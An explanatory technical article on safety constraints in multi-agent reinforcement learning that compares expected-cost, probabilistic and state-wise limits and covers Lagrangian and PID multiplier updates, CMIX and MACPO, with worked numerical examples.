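# Hard and soft constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning: safety, exploration and task performance

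## Constrained Markov games and what "hard" and "soft" mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may control warehouse robots, drones or cars at a junction. At each step, an agent observes some or all of the environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards weighted slightly less. The agent must also explore, taking actions whose consequences it does not yet know, because it cannot learn what an action is worth without trying it.

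Both exploration and the pursuit of reward can cause harm. A robot trying out movements may break its arm before it learns that one of them is dangerous. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward by driving fast, which raises its chance of a collision. Designers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each accident, but then they have to guess how large the penalty should be. With a constraint, the environment instead returns a separate number alongside the reward, called a cost, which records unsafe behaviour, and the designer sets a limit on it.

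A hard constraint is a limit that agents must not exceed, however much reward they would gain by doing so. A soft constraint is a limit that agents may exceed, either in exchange for a penalty or by up to a stated amount, called the budget. A driver who never crosses on red treats the light as a hard constraint, while one who weighs the fine against the time saved treats it as a soft one. The research literature uses both terms more loosely, which causes much of the confusion about what "safe" agents can be guaranteed to do.

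### The constrained Markov game

The standard model for several agents under constraints is the constrained Markov game, which *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) sets out as follows. In state *s*, every agent *i* picks an action *aⁱ* from its own policy, and these actions together form the joint action. The environment then returns one reward for the joint action, assigns each agent its own costs, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the joint action. Each agent can have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for overheating, and each cost has its own limit. The joint policy, the combined rule by which all agents choose their actions, is feasible if the expected total of every agent's every cost stays within the limit for that cost.

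Gu and colleagues study the fully cooperative case, in which all agents share one reward. When agents compete, each has its own reward, so there is no single return to maximise. A solution then has to be some kind of equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

Costs can be separate or shared too. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for cooperating teams, uses one cost for the joint action and one budget per episode for the whole team. In the model of Gu and colleagues, an agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so other agents can affect it only through the states that follow. A team cost can reflect a dangerous combination of actions at the step when it happens, but the cost alone does not show which agent caused it.

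Many cooperative methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm uses information from all the agents, often through a joint critic, a network that estimates the return from the state and everyone's actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. In *SafeDiSTL*, for example, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, each of which depends on one agent's observation. Central training can therefore teach two cars a convention, such as giving way to the right, but each car must then act without information about what the other has just chosen. This restricts which constraints an agent can satisfy by itself. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), which requires its constraints to hold at every timestep, defines each of them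 on an agent's local observations.

### An average, a probability, or every step

Two optimisation problems underlie most of the field. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of the joint policy π. The expected-cost problem is:

> maximise *J*(π) subject to: expected total cost per episode ≤ *d*

The state-wise problem is:

> maximise *J*(π) subject to: *c*(*s*) ≤ *C* at every step of every episode

Here *d* is the budget for the total cost, and *C* is the maximum cost allowed in any single state. With several agents, each constraint applies separately to every agent and every cost.

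*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists expected-cost constraints among the most popular, largely because they are convenient. Expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so a designer can multiply the cost by a weight, combine it with the reward and use an ordinary learning algorithm. This is the idea behind Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on cost. The drawback is that expected cost is an average over starting states and whole episodes. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out that even the optimal policy for the expected-cost problem can violate a per-step limit in individual episodes.

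Suppose that each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 75 episodes and 100 in the other 25. Its average cost is (75 × 0 + 25 × 100) / 100 = 25, so it meets the expected-cost constraint, even though its cost is four times the budget in a quarter of the episodes. Under this constraint, it is as acceptable as a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode.

The uneven policy is not an anomaly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) recounts Eitan Altman's classical result that finite problems with one agent have an optimal policy, but that this policy may have to choose actions at random. If the unsafe action earns more reward than the safe one, the best policy within the budget can be a mixture of the two, in the proportion that uses exactly the whole budget.

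Limits on the probability of violation lie between the average and the state-wise limit, and they come in several versions that can give different verdicts on the same policy. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists one version among the cumulative constraints, which requires an episode's total cost to stay within budget with at least a stated probability. If that probability is 90 per cent, the steady policy passes and the uneven policy fails, since only 75 per cent of its episodes are within budget. Another version limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. If that limit is 30 per cent, the uneven policy passes, since a quarter of its episodes contain unsafe steps, and the steady policy fails, since all of its episodes do. Which policy is safer depends on the harm. The steady policy looks better if each unsafe step wears a joint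 slightly, but the uneven policy looks better if the first unsafe step destroys the robot.

A constraint can also set the probability of safety for each step separately. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define a probabilistic constraint this way and note that it becomes the hard, every-step constraint when the probability reaches 1. At lower probabilities, it can still allow violations in most episodes. If an agent is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, it completes only about 37 per cent of its episodes without a violation.

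The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of limit. An expected-cost budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain an unsafe step, but a budget of 25 gives no such guarantee. Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a cap on the total cost of each individual episode into a limit on every step: the agent tracks its remaining budget, and no step may cost more than that. The steady policy satisfies such a cap, but the uneven one does not.

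When the budget is zero, a constraint on the average total cost also constrains every individual step. Costs are never negative, so an average total of zero means that unsafe events have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a single-agent method, builds on this. It argues against positive budgets in safety-critical work because the amount of violation an algorithm needs in order to learn varies greatly from task to task, so setting a positive budget conflates specifying the problem with tuning the algorithm. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn that a budget of zero may lead to very poor reward. Both points can be true, since engineers often want no violations at all but the algorithm often needs a positive budget to make progress.

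Part of the trade-off between safety and performance follows from logic alone. Any policy with no unsafe steps also meets every expected-cost budget, so the best such policy cannot earn a higher return than the best policy that only has to meet a budget. Wachi and colleagues therefore expect lower reward from the stricter formulations. But this argument compares the best possible policies, and training may not find either of them, so experiments are needed to measure how much return real algorithms give up.

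A state-wise limit can also be impossible to meet. A car that starts an episode ten metres from a wall at motorway speed will hit it under any policy. Li and colleagues switch the objective depending on whether safety is attainable. If it is, the agent maximises reward under the constraint. If not, it minimises the worst future violation.

### Three questions behind two words

"Hard" can describe what a constraint limits, how the limit is enforced, or when it has to hold, so two methods described as having hard constraints can guarantee quite different behaviour.

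Papers disagree most about what a hard constraint limits. Brunke and colleagues reserve "hard" for constraints that hold at every step and call limits on expected total cost "soft". Kushwaha and colleagues call limits on expected cost "hard" because a policy that exceeds them is not a solution, whereas adding a weighted cost to the reward rules out no policy. Their survey also uses "hard" for limits on every step. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) applies the word to a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region, and *SB-TRPO* applies it to an expected cost of zero. When a paper gives no definition, Brunke and colleagues' usage is the safest to assume.

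A method can enforce a constraint by preventing unsafe behaviour or by penalising it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes soft-constraint methods as those that include safety in the objective, so the agent can still explore every action and state. Their main advantage is that they need no explicit model of the agent or the environment, since the agent learns about danger from experience. Methods that prevent unsafe behaviour include safety filters, which replace a proposed unsafe action before the agent carries it out. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calls such filters "hard" and uses "relaxed" for a version with slack, a penalised amount by which the filter may loosen a constraint that it cannot meet.

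How strict a limit is and how strictly an algorithm enforces it can vary independently. Zhao and colleagues describe a class of methods that pursue a strict, state-wise limit through soft penalties, in the hope that the policy settles on one that never violates it. MACPO, the algorithm that Gu and colleagues propose for constrained Markov games, does the opposite. It rules out policy updates that would break the constraint, but the constraint is on average cost.

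Another survey, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses "hard" to mean that the constraint is active during training. By this definition, the constraint in a method that is safe only after training has converged would not count as hard, however strict its final limit. The difference matters far more on a physical robot than in a simulator. In Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms, only one of the online methods with an expected-cost limit has a safety guarantee during training, while seven of the eight with a fixed limit on every step do.

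That pattern is not necessary. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) studies an expected-cost limit that must hold with high probability throughout learning. To meet this limit, the agent needs a policy it already knows to be strictly safe. Even then, the guarantee covers only the expected cost of each policy the agent tries, so a single training episode can still exceed the limit.

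"Hard" and "soft" can also describe two ways of totaling constraint violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) defines "hard" violation as the sum of every excess over the course of training, and "soft" violation as a sum in which safe steps cancel unsafe ones. An agent that exceeds its limit by 3 at one step and stays 3 below it at another has a hard violation of 3 and a soft violation of 0. Readers therefore need to know which sum was used to interpret a low violation figure.

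The answers to the three questions differ across the main families of multi-agent safety methods. The table shows the usual form of each family, though individual algorithms vary.

| Mechanism | What is limited | How | When the limit should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and Lagrange multipliers | Average total cost | Priced | In the finished policy, if training converges |
| Constrained policy updates, such as MACPO | Average total cost | Excluded: the algorithm rejects updates that would exceed the budget | After every update in theory, approximately in practice |
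| Correction of single actions by a filter | Cost at each step | Excluded, or priced where the filter has slack | During training and after, if the filter predicts costs correctly |
| Safe regions, shields and barrier functions | Every state, including those still to come | Excluded | During training and after, if the model behind the region is right |

The guarantees depend heavily on the conditions in the last column. RL-CBF is a single-agent method that corrects actions with a barrier function, a mathematical test of whether an action keeps the system inside a safe region. Wachi and colleagues' table lists it as safe during training, but Zhao and colleagues class it among methods that are safe only after convergence, and stress that its guarantee requires partly known dynamics and a well-calibrated learned model of the rest. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work.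 They formulate their constraint as hard, but the networks that estimate safety learn from data, so they measure the trained policy's safety by experiment and do not claim to have proven it.

### Why several agents are harder than one

With one agent, a designer can in principle list the unsafe actions for each state. With several agents, such a list may not exist. Gu and colleagues mention two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Each car can enter or wait, and of the four joint actions, only the one in which both enter is dangerous. No pair of separate rules excludes only that one, because the cars can collide if both are allowed to enter, and a car that is never allowed to enter never gets across. Excluding only the dangerous combination takes coordination, such as a traffic light, a convention learnt in training, or a filter that checks both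 proposed actions before either car moves.

Assigning a cost to collisions does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a collision costs 100, the pair's budget is 25, and each car enters independently with probability one half. Both cars enter and collide in a quarter of the encounters, so the expected cost is exactly 25 and the constraint holds. This is another example of the uneven policy, here produced by two agents whose individual behaviour looks moderate.

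Now suppose one car keeps learning, finds that entering increases its reward, and does so 80 per cent of the time. The probability of a collision rises to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the expected cost to 40. The joint policy is now infeasible, although the other car's policy has not changed. To bring the pair back within budget on its own, the other car would have to cut its rate of entering from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent.

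Throughout training, each agent's estimates of an action's cost reflect how the other agents behaved when it gathered the experience, and their policies have since changed. Gu, Yang and colleagues note that safe multi-agent methods have to account for an agent's own safety and that of the others in an "unstable" system. One response, used in MACPO, is to keep each agent's policy change small in every update, so that estimates made under the old joint policy remain roughly valid under the new one.

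An agent's action can also cause harm later and to others. Gu and colleagues describe a car that crosses on red. The other cars may be in no danger of hitting pedestrians at that instant, but the resulting traffic can create hazards soon afterwards. In their model, the offending car's action does not enter the other cars' costs at that step, but it changes the next state, which affects their costs from then on. An agent that considers only its own costs can therefore stay within its cost limit while causing its neighbours to exceed theirs.

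## Soft constraints: penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest soft constraint is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight λ, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step, and trains the agents on the result with an ordinary algorithm. The weight sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

The penalty weight λ is difficult to choose. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut through a busy aisle, with a return of 60 and a cost of 125 per episode, or a detour, with a return of 10 and no cost. Its budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. With the penalty, the shortcut scores 60 − 125λ, which beats the detour as long as λ is below 0.4. At 0.39 the robot always takes the shortcut and incurs five times the budgeted cost, while at 0.41 it always takes the detour and uses none of the budget. The best policy within the budget takes the shortcut in one episode out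 of five, for an average cost of 25 and an average return of 20. No fixed weight makes this policy the unique optimum, because at exactly 0.4 every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Most real tasks offer intermediate policies, so the jump is usually less abrupt, but the designer still has to find the right weight without knowing in advance which policies are available.

A weight that works in one task also may not work in another. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) consider two tasks that are identical except that the rewards in one are ten times larger. The best policy is the same in both, but the task with larger rewards needs a weight ten times larger. They add that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably during a single training run as the agent improves.

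With several agents, the balance also depends on what the others do. Take the two cars at the junction, where a collision carries a penalty of 100 before weighting, and suppose a car gains a reward of 10 for entering and λ is 0.3. If the other car enters half the time, the expected weighted penalty for entering is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so waiting is better. If the other car becomes cautious and enters only a tenth of the time, the penalty falls to 3 and entering is better. Each car's restraint lowers the other's expected penalty for entering, so a designer cannot work out the final collision rate from λ alone.

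### From a fixed weight to a multiplier

Lagrangian methods leave the weight to the algorithm, which adjusts it during training. Write *J*_R for the expected return, *J*_C for the expected total cost and *d* for the budget. The problem becomes:

> max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: *J*_R − λ(*J*_C − *d*)

Gu and colleagues explain why this has the same solution as the constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the budget, *J*_C − *d* is positive, so the inner minimisation can lower the whole expression without limit by increasing λ, and the policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy is within the budget, the minimum is at λ = 0 (or at any λ, if the policy uses exactly the whole budget), which leaves only the return. The best policy is therefore the feasible one with the highest return.

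No algorithm can search over every λ for every policy, so in practice it alternates. It holds λ fixed and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, then holds the policy fixed and adjusts λ. The expression above changes with λ at the rate −(*J*_C − *d*), so a small step that lowers it gives the update:

> λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*_C − *d*))

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate, which scales each update. The multiplier rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. The max in the update keeps it from going negative, since a negative multiplier would reward the agents for unsafe behavior. Alternating in this way amounts to swapping the max and the min, which can change the optimal value by an amount called the duality gap.

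Each constraint gets its own multiplier. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents control buildings with solar panels and batteries. One constraint limits the average electricity that all the buildings together draw from the grid. Another requires each building to meet its own demand in the long run, and each agent updates its multiplier for this constraint using only its own unmet demand.

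If no policy can meet the budget, *J*_C − *d* stays positive and λ grows for as long as training continues. The algorithm puts more and more weight on cost without flagging that the budget is infeasible, and the agents drift towards the lowest-cost policy, even if it does nothing useful. To keep a large λ from causing excessively large updates, Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The two weights are equal at λ = 1, and the weight on reward falls to a tenth at λ = 9.

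### One iteration of MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues propose MAPPO-Lagrangian as the soft-constraint counterpart to MACPO. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update.

In each iteration, the agents first run their current joint policy for a batch of episodes and record what happened. The algorithm uses one critic for the team's reward and a separate critic for each cost of each agent. It uses these critics to compute advantages, which estimate how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. *A*_R is the advantage in reward and *A*_C is the advantage in cost, so a positive *A*_C means the action was more dangerous than usual.

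A single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost becomes out of date whenever λ changes, whereas separate critics for reward and cost can be recombined using the current λ. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) show in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that, with one constraint and under simplifying assumptions, separate critics can reduce the mean squared error of the value estimates by up to the variance of λ times the mean squared value of the constraint.

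The algorithm then updates the agents one at a time, in random order, using the combined advantage *A*_R − λ*A*_C for each. If an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, the combined advantage is 1 when λ is 1, and the update makes the action more likely. When λ is 2, the combined advantage is −1, and the update makes the action less likely. The clipping in PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, which is 20 per cent in Gu and colleagues' experiments. If an action has probability 0.5, there is therefore no incentive to move it above 0.6 or below 0.4 in this iteration.

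The algorithm makes five such passes over the data for each agent and updates λ after each pass, using an estimate of how far the agent's cost exceeds its limit. Before moving to the next agent, it reweights the reward advantages to account for the change in the current agent's policy. After updating all the agents, it refits the critics and collects new episodes.

Unlike the textbook rule, the published pseudocode resets λ to zero for every agent at the start of each iteration, so λ has only five passes to grow. The multiplier's learning rate is 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.99. With these settings, an excess cost of 100 adds about 0.001 to λ in each pass, before a correction for how the policy has changed. After five passes, λ would be about 0.005, which would hardly affect the combined advantage unless cost advantages were far larger than reward advantages. The paper's list of settings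 also gives a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78. If the code starts λ at that value, the agents in these experiments were trained mostly with a nearly fixed penalty on cost.

Gu and colleagues report that MAPPO-Lagrangian agents starting from unsafe policies soon brought their costs within the limits. They also found that the cost curves were less steady early in training than MACPO's. They attribute this to the five passes, which can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly. More passes would bring the solution closer but require more computation per iteration. MAPPO-Lagrangian is much easier to implement than MACPO, though, and avoids a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

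*SafeDiSTL* is closer to the textbook method. It keeps one λ for the whole team across iterations and updates it from the average cost of complete episodes. The numbers that follow apply to a persistent λ of this kind.

### The multiplier in numbers

If the robot with the shortcut has a budget of *d* = 25 and η = 0.01, an update at a cost of 125 raises λ by 0.01 × 100 = 1. An update at a cost of 0 lowers λ by only 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so it takes four of these to undo the increase. The increase grows with the cost, but a single update can never lower λ by more than η times the budget.

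Suppose first that the robot always switches immediately to whichever route is better at the current λ. At λ = 0.3 it takes the shortcut, and λ jumps to 1.3. It then takes the detour for four updates while λ falls through 1.05, 0.8 and 0.55 back to 0.3, and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle the robot takes the shortcut a fifth of the time, as the best policy does, but it uses only one route during each update, so its policy is never the right mixture.

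A neural network's behavior takes longer to change. If the robot needs four updates to give up the shortcut, λ climbs from 0.3 to 4.3, and it takes 16 safe updates to bring λ back below 0.4. For most of that time, the penalty is many times higher than needed to keep the robot out of the aisle. In a more complex task, the robot might also stop trying safe actions that look slightly risky.

| | Instant response | Four-update delay |
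|---|---|---|
| Updates at cost 125, per cycle | 1 | 4 |
| Updates at cost 0, per cycle | 4 | 16 |
| Highest λ | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Average cost over the cycle | 25 | 25 |
| Total excess over budget, per cycle | 100 | 400 |

The average cost is 25 in both cases because λ's rises and falls cancel out. Whenever λ ends a cycle where it began without touching zero, the average cost must equal the budget. As with the uneven policy, a reader who sees only the average would conclude that the constraint held, but here the cost varies across training instead of across episodes. The excesses over the budget average 20 per update in both columns. The delay does not raise that figure, because the longer cycle has four times the excess but also lasts four times as long. It does make each unbroken run of violations four times as long. The final policy also depends on when training stops. In both columns, it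 is the detour four times out of five, with half the return of the best policy within the budget, and otherwise it is the shortcut, at five times the permitted cost.

If the budget is zero, λ can never fall, even after the agents improve, because costs are never negative and so neither is *J*_C − 0. If λ starts at zero, it equals η times the total cost measured since training began.

This does no harm in the two-route example, because any λ above 0.4 keeps the robot on the detour, as a zero budget requires. It becomes a problem when some cost remains whatever the agents learn. Policy networks usually give every action a nonzero probability, so as long as an unsafe action is available, the expected cost stays above zero and λ keeps growing. An average of one unsafe step per episode adds 0.01 to λ per update, or 100 over 10,000 updates. With Stooke and colleagues' rescaling, reward then has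 a weight of about 1 per cent. In principle, that still reflects the priorities of someone who wants no violations at all, but the algorithm estimates the reward and cost advantages from noisy samples, and with so little weight on reward, errors in the cost estimates can prevent the agents from learning the task.

If a soft method's budget is set to zero violations, its multiplier λ can therefore only increase, with no guarantee that the violations stop. A small positive budget lets λ fall, but slowly. With *d* = 1, λ takes 400 violation-free updates to fall from 4 to zero. Capping λ prevents runaway growth, but once λ reaches the cap, it is again a fixed penalty whose size the designer has to guess.

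### Why violations occur during training, and what damps them

The algorithm raises λ only after measuring constraint violations in episodes that the agents have already run. If λ starts at zero, the first updates do not penalise unsafe actions. The policy then takes time to respond to a higher λ. If each iteration cuts the probability of an unsafe action by a fifth, roughly the most that the clipping encourages, an action that the policy chooses 90 per cent of the time needs ten iterations to fall below 10 per cent, even if λ reaches the right value immediately.

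Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. They describe the plain multiplier update as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. A heating system run this way would keep increasing its output while the room was too cold and start reducing it only once the room was too warm. In their experiments, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

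The same behaviour appears in the mathematics. For a limit that must hold exactly, *g* = 0, and continuous updates, the policy's parameters **x** follow the equation of a damped oscillator:

> **ẍ** + *A***ẋ** + α*g*∇*g* = 0

The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit like a spring, with a strength set by the multiplier's learning rate α. The matrix *A* provides damping, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. With too little damping, the system overshoots the limit and oscillates around it. Stooke and colleagues add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current violation, with strength β. The damping matrix then becomes *A* + β∇*g*∇*g*ᵀ. The added part is positive semidefinite, so it can increase the damping.

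Their full rule combines three terms, and takes its name, PID, from proportional, integral and derivative control:

> λ = max(0, *K*_P × current excess + *K*_I × accumulated excess + *K*_D × latest rise in cost)

"Excess" here means cost minus budget, so it is negative when the agents are under budget, although the accumulated total cannot go below zero. With *K*_I = 0.01, as before, *K*_P = 0.05 and no accumulated excess at the start, a first cost of 125 sets λ to 1 under the plain rule and 6 under the combined rule, so the agents face a strong penalty much sooner under the combined rule. If the cost stays at 125 for four updates and then drops to 0, the plain rule leaves λ at 3.75, while the combined rule immediately lowers it to 2.5. The derivative term can act before any violation. If the cost rises from 5 to 20, the agents are still within the budget of 25, but with *K*_D = 0.1 the rise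 of 15 adds 1.5 to λ.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on single robots in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where a robot heads for goals among randomly placed hazards. With the plain rule, cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Raising its learning rate removed the oscillations but also reduced the return, because λ swung so sharply that the agent alternated between learning almost entirely about reward and almost entirely about cost. Adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of learning rates. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a task with a four-legged robot.

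PID control does not always improve on a plain multiplier. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival single-agent method, reports no significant difference between the two on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. In one task, where a simulated car drives to goals, PID control had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile episode cost (83 against 64). The two papers used different base algorithms, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither tested several agents learning at once. In that setting, an agent's cost can rise because its neighbours have changed, and a controller tuned to one agent's learning may respond badly.

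PID control also partly fails when the budget is zero. Its proportional term shrinks as soon as cost falls, but the accumulated excess still never decreases.

### What a penalty on the constraint value guarantees

Damping steadies the average cost, but the figures from *Saute RL* show that an average is a poor guide to the worst episodes. Tabas and colleagues trace part of this weakness to the quantity that the algorithm penalises. They study agents that each pursue their own reward under a shared limit, such as buildings that save on their own energy bills but must together keep the voltage safe where they connect to the grid. The joint state is safe when a function of it, *C*, is zero or below, and higher positive values mean worse violations.

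The usual penalty is λ*C*. Unlike the costs discussed so far, *C* is negative in safe states, so λ can fall even though the limit is zero. But safe states also offset unsafe ones in the average. If *C* is −1 in nine states out of ten and +9 in the tenth, the average is zero and the constraint holds, although a tenth of the states are badly unsafe. Tabas and colleagues conclude that this penalty guarantees safety only in expectation, and limits neither how often violations happen nor how severe they are.

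Their remedy is to change only the quantity being penalised. To limit how often violations occur, they replace *C* with an indicator minus β, the permitted probability of a violation. The indicator is 1 when *C* reaches a tolerance δ and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of a violation, so a policy that meets the new constraint is in violation with probability at most β. In the example, the indicator averages 0.1, which is just acceptable if β is 0.1. It would still average 0.1 if the violation were 900 instead of 9.

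To limit severity, they penalise the amount by which *C* exceeds a threshold α, minus an allowance η (not the learning rate used earlier). This bounds the conditional value at risk, which is the average of *C* over the worst cases:

> average of the worst 10 per cent ≤ α + η / 0.1

With α = 0 and η = 0.05, the worst tenth can average at most 0.5. The policy in the example fails because its worst tenth averages 9. The bound is tightest when α is the level that *C* exceeds in exactly a tenth of cases. Nobody knows that level beforehand, so Tabas and colleagues estimated it from a trial run with α = 0.

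They tested both changes on two simulated agents steering towards goals that they could not both reach without leaving the safe region. The indicator penalty brought the probability of violation to its target faster than the original penalty did, and separate critics for reward and cost made it faster still. In the severity test, the original penalty produced a policy with less risk than the target allowed and a correspondingly lower return, while the indicator penalty came close to the target. A penalty with a weak guarantee can therefore make a policy either riskier or more cautious than intended.

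The limit of 10 per cent applies to the probability of a violation in single states, not over whole episodes, and states early in an episode count for more. With a discount factor of 0.99, most of the weight falls on roughly the first hundred steps. The guarantee also holds only for a joint policy that meets the new constraint, so it does not cover violations before the policy does so. Because the new penalties again measure only violations, λ again falls slowly. With β = 0.1, its largest possible rise in one update is nine times its largest possible fall.

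### Peak and average limits together: CMIX

Some tasks have both constraints that must hold at every step and constraints that must hold on average. For example, vehicles that relay data for one another may need to keep the delay below a maximum at every step and the average transmission rate above a minimum. In *CMIX*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2021) proposed what they believed was the first algorithm to handle both "peak" and "average" constraints with centralised training and decentralised execution.

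CMIX turns the task itself into another average constraint by requiring the return to reach a target that moves with the rewards the agents are earning. For each constraint, it estimates a margin, the amount by which the agents meet it or fall short, and looks for the joint policy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If the transmission rate is 2 below its minimum while the return is 5 above its target, the agents work on the transmission rate until the return has the smaller margin, then work on the return. CMIX uses no multiplier, and the designer does not have to choose how to weight the return against the transmission rate.

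For the peak limits, however, CMIX goes back to a fixed penalty. Whenever the agents break one, the algorithm subtracts a large constant from the reward and from the quantity that each average constraint bounds, which reduces all the margins at once. The peak limits were meant to hold at every step, but this penalty makes them soft, because a large enough gain can outweigh the expected penalty. If the constant is 1,000 and an action has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a limit, the expected penalty is 10, so the action is still worth taking if it improves the smallest margin by 15.

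Under decentralised execution, each agent chooses its action using its own smallest margin, which may belong to a different constraint from the team's smallest margin. For example, one vehicle may act to improve the return while the team's smallest margin is on the transmission rate. Liu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises the gap between the team's smallest margin and the value that results when every agent uses its own. This reduces the mismatch but does not rule it out.

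Liu and colleagues report that CMIX met both kinds of limit in a small blocking game and a large vehicle-network routing task, while three standard multi-agent algorithms did not. Those three were not designed to respect constraints, so a fairer test is the comparison with C-IQL, a version of independent learning that Liu and colleagues extended to handle constraints in a similar way. *DePAint* (2023) later addressed both kinds of limit with a decentralised algorithm.

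During training, CMIX agents sometimes explore by acting at random, and a random action can break a peak limit however large the penalty is. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) treats this as unavoidable because an agent that does not know the constraint functions in advance has to violate them to learn where they lie.

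## Constrained policy updates: MACPO and its guarantee

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agents have exceeded the cost limit. A constrained policy update instead estimates a new policy's cost before the agents adopt it, and accepts the policy only if the estimate is within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for a single agent. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which Gu and colleagues proposed alongside MAPPO-Lagrangian, extends it to cooperating teams.

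### Trust regions

The algorithm has to estimate the new policy's return and cost before running it, using episodes run under the old policy. For each state in those episodes, it averages the advantages of the possible actions, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. The total, called a surrogate, estimates how much the return would change. It is accurate only for small policy changes, because a very different policy would lead the agents into states that the old episodes may not include.

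A trust region restricts each update to policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities and grows roughly with the square of the difference. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, a shift to 51/49 has a KL divergence of about 0.0002, and a shift to 60/40 about 0.02. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known bound for one agent:

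> change in return ≥ surrogate − *C* × (largest KL divergence in any state), where *C* = 4γ max|*A*| / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and max|*A*| is the largest absolute advantage. Keeping the old policy makes both terms on the right zero. An agent that always chooses its new policy to maximize the right-hand side therefore never lowers its return.

### One agent after another

When several agents update at once, changes that would each help on their own can lower the team's reward. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents draw random numbers with averages of −0.25 and 0.25, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The first agent gains by raising its average, because the other's is positive, and the second gains by lowering its average, because the other's is negative. The trust region lets each average move by 1. If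 both agents move at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If the first agent moves to 0.75 before the second updates, the second raises its average to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

Updating in sequence works in general because the advantage of a joint action is a sum of individual advantages:

> *A*(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ⁿ) = *A*¹(*s*, *a*¹) + *A*²(*s*, *a*¹, *a*²) + … + *A*ⁿ(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ⁿ)

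Each term measures what one agent's action adds to the expected return, given the actions of the agents before it and assuming that those after it follow their old policies. Suppose the two cars at the junction earn 10 if exactly one of them enters and nothing otherwise. If each enters half the time, the average reward is 5. If the first car enters, the expected reward is still 5, so its advantage is 0. If the second car then waits, the reward is 10, so its advantage is 5. The sum, 5, is the advantage of the joint action. When every agent in turn chooses an action with a positive advantage given the earlier choices, the total is positive too.

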